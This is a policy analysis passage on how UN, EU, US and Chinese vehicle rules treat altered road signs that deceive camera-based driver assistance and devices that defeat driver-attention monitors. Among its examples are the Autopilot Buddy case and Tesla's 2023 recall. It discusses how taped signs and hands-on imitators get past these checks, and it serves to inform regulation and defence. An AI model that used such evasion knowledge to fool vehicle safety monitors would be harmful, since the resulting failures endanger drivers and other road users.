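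At its meeting on 3 September 2026, the group invited members to consider a "general refresh of Annex 5". The invitation came up in connection with British proposals on remotely operated vehicles, but the refresh could also add an entry on altered signs and sensors. It could at least put the advice about correlating data next to the threats it would help counter.

### How much an example can matter

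An earlier dispute over Annex 5 shows why such an entry would need careful wording. Item 4.1 concerns spoofing, in which an attacker sends the vehicle messages that appear to come from someone else. In 2022, its examples were "802.11p V2X during platooning" and satellite-navigation messages, as quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). V2X is radio communication between a vehicle and its surroundings, and platooning is driving in a closely spaced, electronically linked convoy. The listed mitigation requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives.

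For satellite navigation, that seemed to call for cryptographic authentication of the signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), SAE International asked for clarification in July 2022. In January 2023, it warned GRVA of a "potential design restriction" and argued for leaving the example out until the technology was widely available in production. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union confirmed that the technology was not yet deployed. The American expert added that other methods could perform just as well, but UNECE had not mentioned them.

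The British expert thought there had been a misunderstanding, because the regulation does not mandate any technology. SAE agreed that the text contains no such mandate but said that an example could become a requirement in practice. This had already happened to one Tier 2 supplier, a company that supplies a carmaker's direct suppliers.

UNECE revised the entry, but not in the way SAE wanted. The cyber security group had proposed the revision before the January meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group considered the term "802.11p" outdated and platooning too rare to be a good example. It replaced them with messages that vehicles use to announce their presence and coordinate manoeuvres. The World Forum adopted the revision in June 2023 by 35 votes to none, and it took effect on 5 January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). SAE made another proposal on satellite navigation in April 2023, but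 the example is still in the current text.

If one example can change what a supplier has to build, adding "altered road signs" to Annex 5 would probably have a real effect, even without a new duty in the body of the regulation. The same history suggests that the new example should not be paired with a specific defence. Requiring adversarial training, for instance, could discourage manufacturers from using a map check instead. It would be safer to describe the required result, for example that a single manipulated sign must not cause dangerous acceleration or braking.

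### What an authority would have to test

Because the authority checks the measures the manufacturer has documented, some defences are much easier to approve than others. Suppose a manufacturer states that its car will not exceed the mapped speed limit without the driver's confirmation. An engineer can put up a genuine 85 mph sign on a test road that the map lists as 35 mph, drive past with cruise control on and see whether the set speed changes. The test needs no sticker, so the result does not depend on which markings deceive the camera.

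A claim that the camera resists altered signs is harder to check. The authority would have to choose the alterations, distances, speeds and lighting, and decide how many errors to allow. It would also need a lot of runs. If a car passes n independent runs without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After three clean runs, the upper limit on the misreading rate is about 63%, so the car could still misread the sign more than half the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The Italian criteria allow at most two days for repeating tests on a vehicle. Fitting 300 runs into two eight-hour days would mean one about every three minutes, and would test only one marking in one set of conditions.

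The authority can rely partly on the manufacturer's own tests. In Italy, the technical service reviews the risk analysis and earlier results, then chooses which physical tests to repeat at the manufacturer's site or an accredited laboratory. The service is supposed to pay particular attention to the threats in Annex 5, so altered signs are again likely to get less attention.

Its scoring system could also allow a vehicle to pass despite a weak answer. Assessors give each item on their checklist 0, 1 or 2 points. The vehicle fails if any item scores 0 or the average is below 1.7, so up to 30% of the items can score 1. If an assessor gave 1 point for a risk assessment that was sound except for ignoring altered signs, the vehicle could still pass, provided the results of the repeated tests were also satisfactory.

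Assessors may also lack expertise in machine learning. In Italy, a cybersecurity assessor needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years in a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434. The requirements do not include machine learning, although the technical service normally brings in outside experts for the tests.

### Audit proposals for AI in vehicles

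Specialists from the supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik argue in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* that UN Regulation No. 155 does not address aspects specific to AI. They propose 50 technical requirements to supplement the existing rules, covering performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation.

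Requirement 7 is the most relevant to tampering. It requires the system to stay within an allowed worst-case error, whether the worst case results from weather, lighting or an adversarial attack. An auditor would therefore not have to decide whether an altered sign is a cyber threat or an ordinary hazard. The team strongly recommends the requirement at all four ASIL levels. It considers compliance easy to measure, but says adapting the requirement to a particular use takes major work. Someone still has to decide how large the allowed error is and which attacks to include.

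Under Requirement 30, training and test data must be independent, so an auditor should use altered signs that the developers have not seen. Under Requirement 33, the model's decisions must be explained, and the explanations could reveal that a sign-reading model relies more on a sign's background than on its number.

The team tried these three requirements in an audit of a traffic sign recognition system, but one trial cannot show that such audits would make cars harder to deceive. An audit should also test how recognition errors affect the car's behaviour. If the car uses signs to set its speed, the auditor should measure how much a false reading changes that speed.

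PRISSMA, a French research project on validating automated vehicles, offers a method for choosing what to test. In its *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues first identify the data and functions that need protection, including the integrity of sensor data. They then survey the threats and select those whose countermeasures need validation. They treat attacks on sensors and adversarial examples separately from the Annex 5 list, which is sensible because that list contains little on either.

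An authority could adopt such a requirement without waiting for a new Annex 5. The regulation requires authorities to share their assessment methods, including minimum performance levels, through a secure UN database before first using them. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If authorities cannot resolve a disagreement, GRVA has to agree on a common interpretation, which every authority must follow. A single authority could therefore force a decision on whether the regulation covers altered signs by including them in its criteria.

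## Checking the other rules that apply

An authority can approve a car under UN Regulation No. 155 without asking how the car responds to an altered sign. Other rules are more explicit about deception, but the most explicit ones do not bind the makers of driver-assistance systems. The European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples, but most of it does not apply directly to cars. American guidance mentions modified road signs, but it is voluntary.

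### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its strictest design duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

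A taped speed limit sign fits the wording of Article 15 better than that of UN Regulation No. 155, in which UNECE defines cyber security partly by threats to electronic components. Article 15 is about a system's outputs, which the tape changes. The person who applies the tape must be unauthorised but need not be malicious, so a prank on the car could also count.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers ordinary failures. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This paragraph covers faded signs and graffiti that wasn't aimed at cars. Because Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks, engineers working under it would have less reason to argue about why a sign looks the way it does.

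Article 15 sets no maximum error rate. Measures against attacks must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they do not have to declare its accuracy under attack, which can be much lower.

The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analysed the Act while it was still a proposal, adds that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. On that view, a developer could meet the requirement partly with a check outside the neural network, such as comparing a detected sign with a map.

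### Why most of the Act does not apply directly to cars

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. Section B contains the main vehicle laws: Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on type approval and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, known as the General Safety Regulation. Article 2(2) lists the only provisions of the Act that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them.

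The EU changed that list in July 2026 with the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a law meant to make the Act simpler to apply. The original wording, reproduced by the research group ETO, listed Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112. Three other articles, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes), apply only where the product law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 15 still does not apply directly.

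The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Article 2(2) keeps those duties from applying directly to cars, so this date is not a deadline for cars to resist adversarial inputs.

### How the requirements could enter vehicle law

Articles 102 to 109 amend the product laws themselves. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds a paragraph to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation. When the Commission adopts detailed rules under Article 11 on AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) "into account". The legal reference site ai-act-law.eu gives a matching amendment to Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858. Both amendments have applied since 27 July 2026.

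This has not yet created a new test for driver-assistance systems. The Commission has to write a vehicle rule before an approval authority can check a car against it.

The first route may not cover driver assistance, because Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is about automated and fully automated vehicles. This route has already produced Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, that regulation supplements performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The European Commission (2026) widened its scope in March and aligned it with the UN's framework, but that was four months before the duty to consider Article 15 took effect.

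The second route is broader, because Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858 lets the Commission update the list of rules that vehicles must meet for approval. The Commission could add a rule on AI in driver assistance. Intelligent speed assistance would be an obvious candidate. The EU has required it in all new cars since July 2024, and many cars use a camera to read the speed limit. Its detailed rules come under Article 6 of the General Safety Regulation. The AI Act did not amend that article, so the Commission can revise the rules without any formal duty to consider Article 15 of the Act.

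Taking a requirement into account is also weaker than adopting it. The Commission could consider adversarial examples and conclude that UN Regulation No. 155 already deals with them well enough. The Omnibus recitals are more definite, stating that the product laws in Section B "will, in due course, incorporate" requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. But recitals explain a law without imposing duties, and these give no date.

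The commitment for machinery is firmer than the one for vehicles. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which took it out of the Act's direct reach, but it also required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Carmakers have no such date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would amend both vehicle laws to simplify technical requirements and testing. Lawmakers could use the negotiations on that proposal to set a date for vehicles too.

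### Which driver-assistance functions would count

Even a new vehicle rule would have to consider Article 15 only for safety components, and the Omnibus narrowed that term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify.

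Automatic emergency braking clearly counts, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A sign reader that can set cruise control to 85 mph on a 35 mph road should count too, because it endangers people when it fails, even though cruise control is mainly a convenience. A reader that only displays the limit is a harder case, because its maker could reasonably call it user assistance.

Whether a component meets the definition depends on what would happen if it failed, for whatever reason. So it shouldn't matter that, as a manufacturer might object, a camera deceived by tape works exactly as built and has not failed or malfunctioned. Once the component qualifies, the requirements to consider include the one on attacks.

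The Omnibus does offer a way to gain experience before any vehicle rule exists. Under the new *Article 60a*, a member state may let manufacturers test AI in Section B products under real-world conditions, to assess it against Articles 8 to 15. The state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. For vehicles, the authority responsible under vehicle law can supervise the tests. A member state could therefore have its approval authority observe how a car handles altered signs on a closed road years before it is required to do so.

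### From the 2021 recommendations to prEN 18282

Dede and colleagues had already set out many of these ideas in their 2021 report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. They recommended validating the security of AI models and data systematically, including after the car is on the road. They also wanted carmakers to manage AI security across their suppliers, combine it with conventional cybersecurity, learn from incidents and build expertise. These recommendations were not binding and did not specify what a validation should consist of.

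A draft European standard, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, dated May 2026), begins to fill that in. It gives cybersecurity specifications for high-risk AI systems in support of Article 15(5). One clause has separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving adversarial attacks, and on limiting their effects. Another, on adversarial testing, requires developers to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and consider what the attacker knows.

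The draft's section on the attacker's knowledge could matter most for perception. If developers have to state their assumptions about the attacker, a carmaker can see whether a supplier tested its sign reader against an attacker who knew about the defence. The draft is a useful supplement to ISO/PAS 8800, which has no heading on adversarial inputs.

Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised" third parties, but the draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious" ones, wording it takes from a recital of the Act. Someone who tapes a sign out of curiosity is unauthorised but perhaps not malicious. The draft's introduction uses "unauthorized", so the narrower definition may be an oversight that the standards bodies can still correct.

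The draft also allows a developer to use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, and to justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that no measures can eliminate every risk.

The draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, which looks optimistic if the comments lead to substantial changes. Once the EU cites a standard like this in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. That presumption is of little direct use to a carmaker while Article 15 does not apply to cars. A carmaker could still require a supplier by contract to follow the standard, since CEN-CENELEC allows its use for systems outside the high-risk category.

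### United States: certification by the manufacturer, recalls by NHTSA

No American authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards by testing cars and investigating complaints. No federal standard covers vehicle cybersecurity. FMVSS 127 comes closest to addressing tampering, since it requires a warning when something obstructs a sensor of the emergency-braking system.

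NHTSA's main advice is in its voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). NHTSA advises manufacturers to consider the risk that someone will manipulate what the sensors receive, such as by modifying road signs, blinding cameras, or jamming or spoofing lidar and radar. It also mentions provoking false positives in machine learning, which covers appearing attacks.

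An engineer who wants to include altered signs in a TARA can therefore cite a government document that explicitly mentions them. However, the guidance contains no test and no required level of resistance, and nobody is assigned to check the result.

NHTSA's main binding power is the recall. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must notify the agency and the owners and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer does not start one. A defect does not have to breach a federal standard, so a car could meet every one and still need a recall because it is too easy to deceive.

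A demonstration can lead to a recall even if no criminal has carried out the attack. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its internet connection. But that attack worked from far away and could have reached many vehicles, while a taped sign affects only passing cars that misread it. NHTSA also closed its investigation of phantom braking in Teslas without a recall, because it saw little danger to drivers. If a demonstration showed a car misreading a taped sign, and there were no known crashes, the agency would probably act only if the effect was worse than a brief change of speed.

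NHTSA also depends on hearing about incidents. Its crash-reporting requirement for Level 2 and automated driving systems needs periodic approval from the White House budget office. In 2026, NHTSA asked for a three-year extension, with changes to reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. Even a full renewal would do little to reveal altered signs that cause no crash.

### China: a binding cybersecurity standard

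China has a mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024. It has applied to new models since 1 January 2026, and from 1 January 2028 it will also apply to models already approved. Like UN Regulation No. 155, it requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system. It goes further by setting technical requirements for the vehicle and methods for testing them, which leaves the manufacturer and the authorities less to negotiate.

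Those technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. A tester can try to send the car a false message or install unauthorised software. Both are attacks on the car's electronics, so a manufacturer could pass such tests even if the car's camera reads tape as part of a number. More precise test lists make gaps like this easier to overlook.

A second mandatory standard is to cover the safety of "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft in September 2025 and proposed applying it to new models from 1 January 2027. The draft combines track and public-road tests with requirements for driver monitoring, and mostly addresses ordinary traffic hazards and inattentive drivers. Testers could conveniently add an altered sign to the track tests, because they already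 control the scene and measure what the car does, not just what its camera detects.

China is preparing a separate national regulation for automated driving. A Chinese delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the draft UN rules but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session notes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### UN rules for automated driving

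The UN's rules for automated driving do not apply to Level 2 systems, but they matter here because a manufacturer often uses the same cameras and perception software at several levels of automation.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. It requires the manufacturer to guard against foreseeable misuse by the driver and tampering with the system. Cyber attacks must not impair the system's effectiveness, and the manufacturer demonstrates this by complying with UN Regulation No. 155. Whether that requirement covers an altered sign therefore depends on the disputed question of what counts as a cyber threat. Regulation No. 157 was on the Council of the European Union's list of regulations that the World Forum might amend in June 2026.

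At that session, the World Forum also adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The rules have two versions with the same technical content. One is UN Regulation No. 185, which, like UN Regulation No. 155, falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, and countries such as the United States can adopt it into their own systems.

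More than half of the 62 members of the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation No. 185 and approved it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The secretary of the UN working party expected it to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of the global version into national law, or give written reasons if they decide they cannot. Adoption in Geneva therefore did not change the rules for cars sold in the United States.

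Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026. An authority can ask for evidence about altered signs as part of the safety case, but it can also accept one that doesn't mention them.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a vehicle-security company, describes the regulation's approach to cyber security as consistent with UN Regulation No. 155. The regulation's general safety target may be more useful against tampering. AUTOCRYPT says an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent driver who misread a taped 35 as an 85 would still see that the road was unsuitable for 85 mph. An automated car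 that sped up would be less safe than that driver, whether the cause was tape, rust or snow. McAfee's published test makes the tape foreseeable, and checking the sign against a map could prevent much of the harm. A manufacturer could more plausibly argue that an optimised sticker of unknown design was unforeseeable.

The reporting duties are less promising. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal on which cyber security problems manufacturers should report. It would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is an electronic control unit) with any cyber security threat identified to such a unit, and delete an entry on manipulation of the system's control channel. The new wording is broader because it doesn't require a successful attack, but it still refers to a control unit, and tape on a sign doesn't compromise one. If the proposal becomes final, a manufacturer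 could decide that it need not report an altered sign as a cyber security problem, although it might have to report a crash caused by one as a safety event.

Level 2 systems that combine steering and speed control come under UN Regulation No. 171 instead, in which UNECE states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". For driver assistance, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Binding on driver assistance? | Deliberate deception of perception | Who checks |
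|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly | Names adversarial examples | Approval authority, if vehicle law adopts it |
| prEN 18282 | No, draft | Clauses on adversarial attacks and testing | The carmaker, if it requires the standard by contract |
| NHTSA guidance | No | Names modified road signs and sensor manipulation | Nobody |
| US recall powers | Yes | Not named, but a defect could include it | NHTSA, after sale |
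| GB 44495-2024 | Yes | Focuses on electronics, communications and data | Chinese authorities |
| Chinese combined driver-assistance standard | Draft of September 2025 | Focuses on traffic hazards and driver attention | Chinese authorities |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No, Level 3 lane keeping | Tampering with the system; cyber security through No. 155 | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No, automated driving from January 2027 (expected) | Cyber security in line with No. 155; general safety target | Approval authority |

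## Handling tampering by the driver or owner

Driver assistance depends on a person supervising it, and that person can tamper with the equipment that checks for supervision. Unlike an outsider who puts tape on a road sign or a sensor, the driver has lawful access to the car at any time and gains convenience from the tampering, because the car stops prompting them to pay attention. Passengers and other road users share the danger without having a say.

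Some defences against outsiders are of little use against a driver or owner. A carmaker cannot keep drivers away from their own cars, and a warning achieves little if the driver tampered to avoid warnings.

### How a car monitors its driver

Many cars measure torque, the twisting force on the steering column, because hands on the wheel usually produce some. Others have touch sensors in the rim of the wheel. Sensors in the seat and belt buckle detect whether the seat is occupied and the belt is fastened. A cabin camera, often with infrared lighting for night driving, tracks the driver's head and eyes.

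All of these methods measure attention indirectly. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or look at the road while thinking about something else. Combining the methods makes tampering harder, because a device that imitates hands on the wheel does not affect a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

### The action against a defeat device in 2018

Companies have sold devices that defeat the hands-on check. On 19 June 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of one, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it and to respond by 29 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot ‘Nag Reduction Device’ Targeted by U.S. Agency* (2018). The seller marketed it as a way to reduce the "nagging" of Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with steering assistance. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* says the device's main function is to disable the feature that warns drivers when it detects no hands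 on the wheel. NHTSA could act because it regulates motor vehicle equipment, which includes aftermarket devices.

The seller insisted the device was only for closed tracks. Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* (2018) describes that use as hard to imagine. Tesla supported NHTSA's action, and the seller later listed the product as discontinued. The action removed one product from the market but did not fix the weakness in the hands-on check that had made it possible.

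### The Tesla recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. It acknowledged that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added more checks on drivers and eventually suspended them from using the steering assistance if they were repeatedly inattentive, as Teslarati reported.

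NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the evidence behind the recall. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

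For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. Some may have used defeat devices, which NHTSA did not count separately, but an inattentive driver can also pass a weak check without tampering. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also criticised the steering assistance for switching off when the driver adjusted the steering by hand, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The systems NHTSA tested from other makes paused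 the assistance and then resumed it.

The figures do not give a crash rate. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy worked. By then, updated cars had been involved in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). In tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. If the update does not make warnings start earlier when the camera is obscured, it offers little extra protection against a driver who tampers with the camera.

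NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. This figure doesn't measure how well the update works. NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla's more capable "Full Self-Driving" feature since October 2025, but over traffic violations such as running red lights (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

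### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

UN Regulation No. 171, the rule for Level 2 systems, took effect in September 2024, and the EU added it to its vehicle law from 1 September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

Paragraph 5.1.3, the main clause on tampering in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the manufacturer to take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver and against unauthorised modification of the system's software and hardware. UNECE does not define "effective", so the approval authority has to judge whether the measures meet that standard.

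Under paragraph 3.4.4(a) of Annex 3, the authority must confirm that the manufacturer has considered foreseeable misuse, intentional modification and cyber-attacks that affect safety. Paragraph 3.5.4 requires good communication between the departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity, which makes it harder for either to treat a defeat device as the other's responsibility.

The regulation is more precise about monitoring. Under paragraph 5.5.3.2.2, the assistance may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the system can monitor the driver's engagement. Paragraph 5.5.4.2.1.1 requires it to check both hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, paragraph 5.5.4.2.6 allows at most the following delays, counted from the moment the system judges that the driver has let go or looked away:

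| Lapse | First request | Stronger request | Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 18 s |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |

A driver who uses a device to imitate hands on the wheel therefore still has to pass the eye check. But a car at 130 km/h travels about 650 metres in 18 seconds. In 50 of the 109 Tesla crashes with usable data, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver who looked away just as such a hazard appeared might crash before the first request.

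The UNECE regulation leaves some room for tampering with the camera. If the system temporarily cannot assess the driver's eyes, paragraph 5.5.4.2.1.2 forbids it from leaving its lane but does not require it to switch off, and the regulation sets no limit on how long this may last. A manufacturer could close this gap by ending the assistance in a controlled way if the camera stays blocked.

Paragraph 5.5.4.2.8.1 requires a lockout for the rest of the drive after prolonged inattention, at least when the car has begun to stop itself more than once. A successful defeat device would also prevent the lockout, because the system would register an attentive driver. Paragraph 7.2.3 requires manufacturers to report the number of these stops each year, but not suspected defeat devices. A low number could therefore mean that drivers are attentive or that defeat devices are working.

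### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

The first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It covers systems that start manoeuvres themselves or do not ask the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A device that imitates hands is useless in a car that does not ask for hands on the wheel, so a driver who wants to avoid supervision would have to fool the camera instead.

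UN members adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The draft allowed the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. ETSC objects that looking at the road does not prove that a driver is thinking about it, and UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess this.

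Norway's representative welcomed the draft's better driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

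More changes went forward for a vote in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists amendments to the original version's paragraphs on visual disengagement and disabling activation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal for the 01 series that would let systems withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

### Foreseeable misuse or feature abuse

Suppose a driver fits a device that makes the car register hands on the wheel, then reads messages on the motorway. The driver had to obtain and fit the device, and presumably knows what the warnings are for, so this looks like feature abuse, which ISO 21448 excludes. A team working under that standard could therefore leave the case unaddressed. ISO/SAE 21434 might still cover it, since its definition of an attack does not require malice, but the cybersecurity team could object that the driver wants convenience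 and is not attacking anything.

The same case also fits foreseeable misuse. The driver is using the feature on a suitable road but not supervising it as the maker intended. Makers can foresee this because they know that passive supervision is boring and that some people will pay to silence the warnings. The danger is the same as when a driver reads messages with one hand resting on the wheel, which the maker has to consider anyway.

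An act can be both abusive and foreseeable. ISO 21448 explicitly excludes abuse, so it probably does not require the maker to guard against the device, but it does require the maker to deal with inattentive drivers whom the monitoring wrongly accepts as attentive. A better camera could help with both the device and inattentive drivers.

How tampering is classified matters less under UN Regulation No. 171, because paragraph 5.1.3 covers both misuse and modification, and UNECE's introduction refers to "misuse or abuse". The classification could still matter for a removable device that alters no part of the system. If using such a device is not a modification, the maker's duty depends on whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

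The maker of a widely used system can expect some owners to use a tampering device, even if it cannot predict which ones. If one owner in 1,000 used one, there would be about 2,000 in the recalled Tesla fleet. Even at one in 100,000, the expected number would be about 20, and the chance of there being none would be negligible if owners decided independently.

Openly sold devices are stronger evidence that tampering is foreseeable than a few home-made ones the maker has never heard of, because buyers need no skill and the maker can find the product by searching. Since NHTSA's public action in June 2018, a maker that relies on a similar hands-on check can hardly call the defeat of that check unforeseeable.

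The duty also protects people outside the car, who have broken no rule, and it requires effective measures, not a system that nobody can defeat. These are reasons to support the duty, even though a maker could object that it grows simply because more people break the rules.

### False warnings

Stricter monitoring will sometimes flag attentive drivers as inattentive. Sunglasses or low sun can hide the eyes from a camera, and a light grip may produce too little torque to detect. Drivers who get many false warnings may ignore them or buy a device to stop them, so stricter monitoring could lead to more tampering.

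Supporters of strict monitoring can answer that better sensors reduce the annoyance. UNECE already allows systems to delay a hands-on request by up to five more seconds if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. Requiring repeated failures before a lockout also helps, but less if the driver's sunglasses cause every failure.

### In-car surveillance

A cabin camera can record the driver's face on every trip, and insurers, employers and the police might want the pictures. In paragraph 5.6(h), UNECE requires manufacturers to explain "privacy management" to drivers, but explaining it does not limit what manufacturers collect.

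The usual way to protect drivers' privacy is to analyse the images in the car and delete them at once. The European Union requires this of drowsiness and distraction warning systems in Article 6 of its General Safety Regulation, which also bars third parties from accessing the data. Cameras in cars are likely to become more common in any case. In 2026, the UN's World Forum adopted a separate regulation on distraction warnings by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

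If a car deletes all of its monitoring data, investigators may be unable to tell a defeated monitor from a faulty one. NHTSA's findings about Tesla relied heavily on video and data logs from the cars. A reasonable compromise is to save the monitor's status from before a crash, such as whether the camera was blocked and which warnings the monitor gave, but no pictures of the driver. This would reveal a blocked camera, but not a device that perfectly imitated an attentive driver.

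### Repair, replacement parts and modification

A maker could guard against modification by disabling assistance whenever the car detects a part it does not recognise, but this would also affect owners who had a windscreen camera replaced by an independent garage. CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA’s New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026) notes that cameras and radar typically need recalibrating after collision repair. If only the maker's own dealers had the tools for this, a rule against tampering would protect those dealers' repair business as well as road users.

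Makers can reply that a badly aligned camera is dangerous no matter who fitted it, and that they cannot vouch for parts they have not tested. UNECE requires the system to detect sensor blockage and misalignment but does not specify who may authorise a modification, so a maker can treat an independent repair as unauthorised.

Testing how a part performs would be better than checking who made it. After a repair, the car could run a calibration test that any qualified garage can start, and enable driver assistance if the part passes. The test would miss a part designed to pass it and send false readings later, so carmakers have a stronger case for locking the software that evaluates the driver than for locking every camera or steering wheel.

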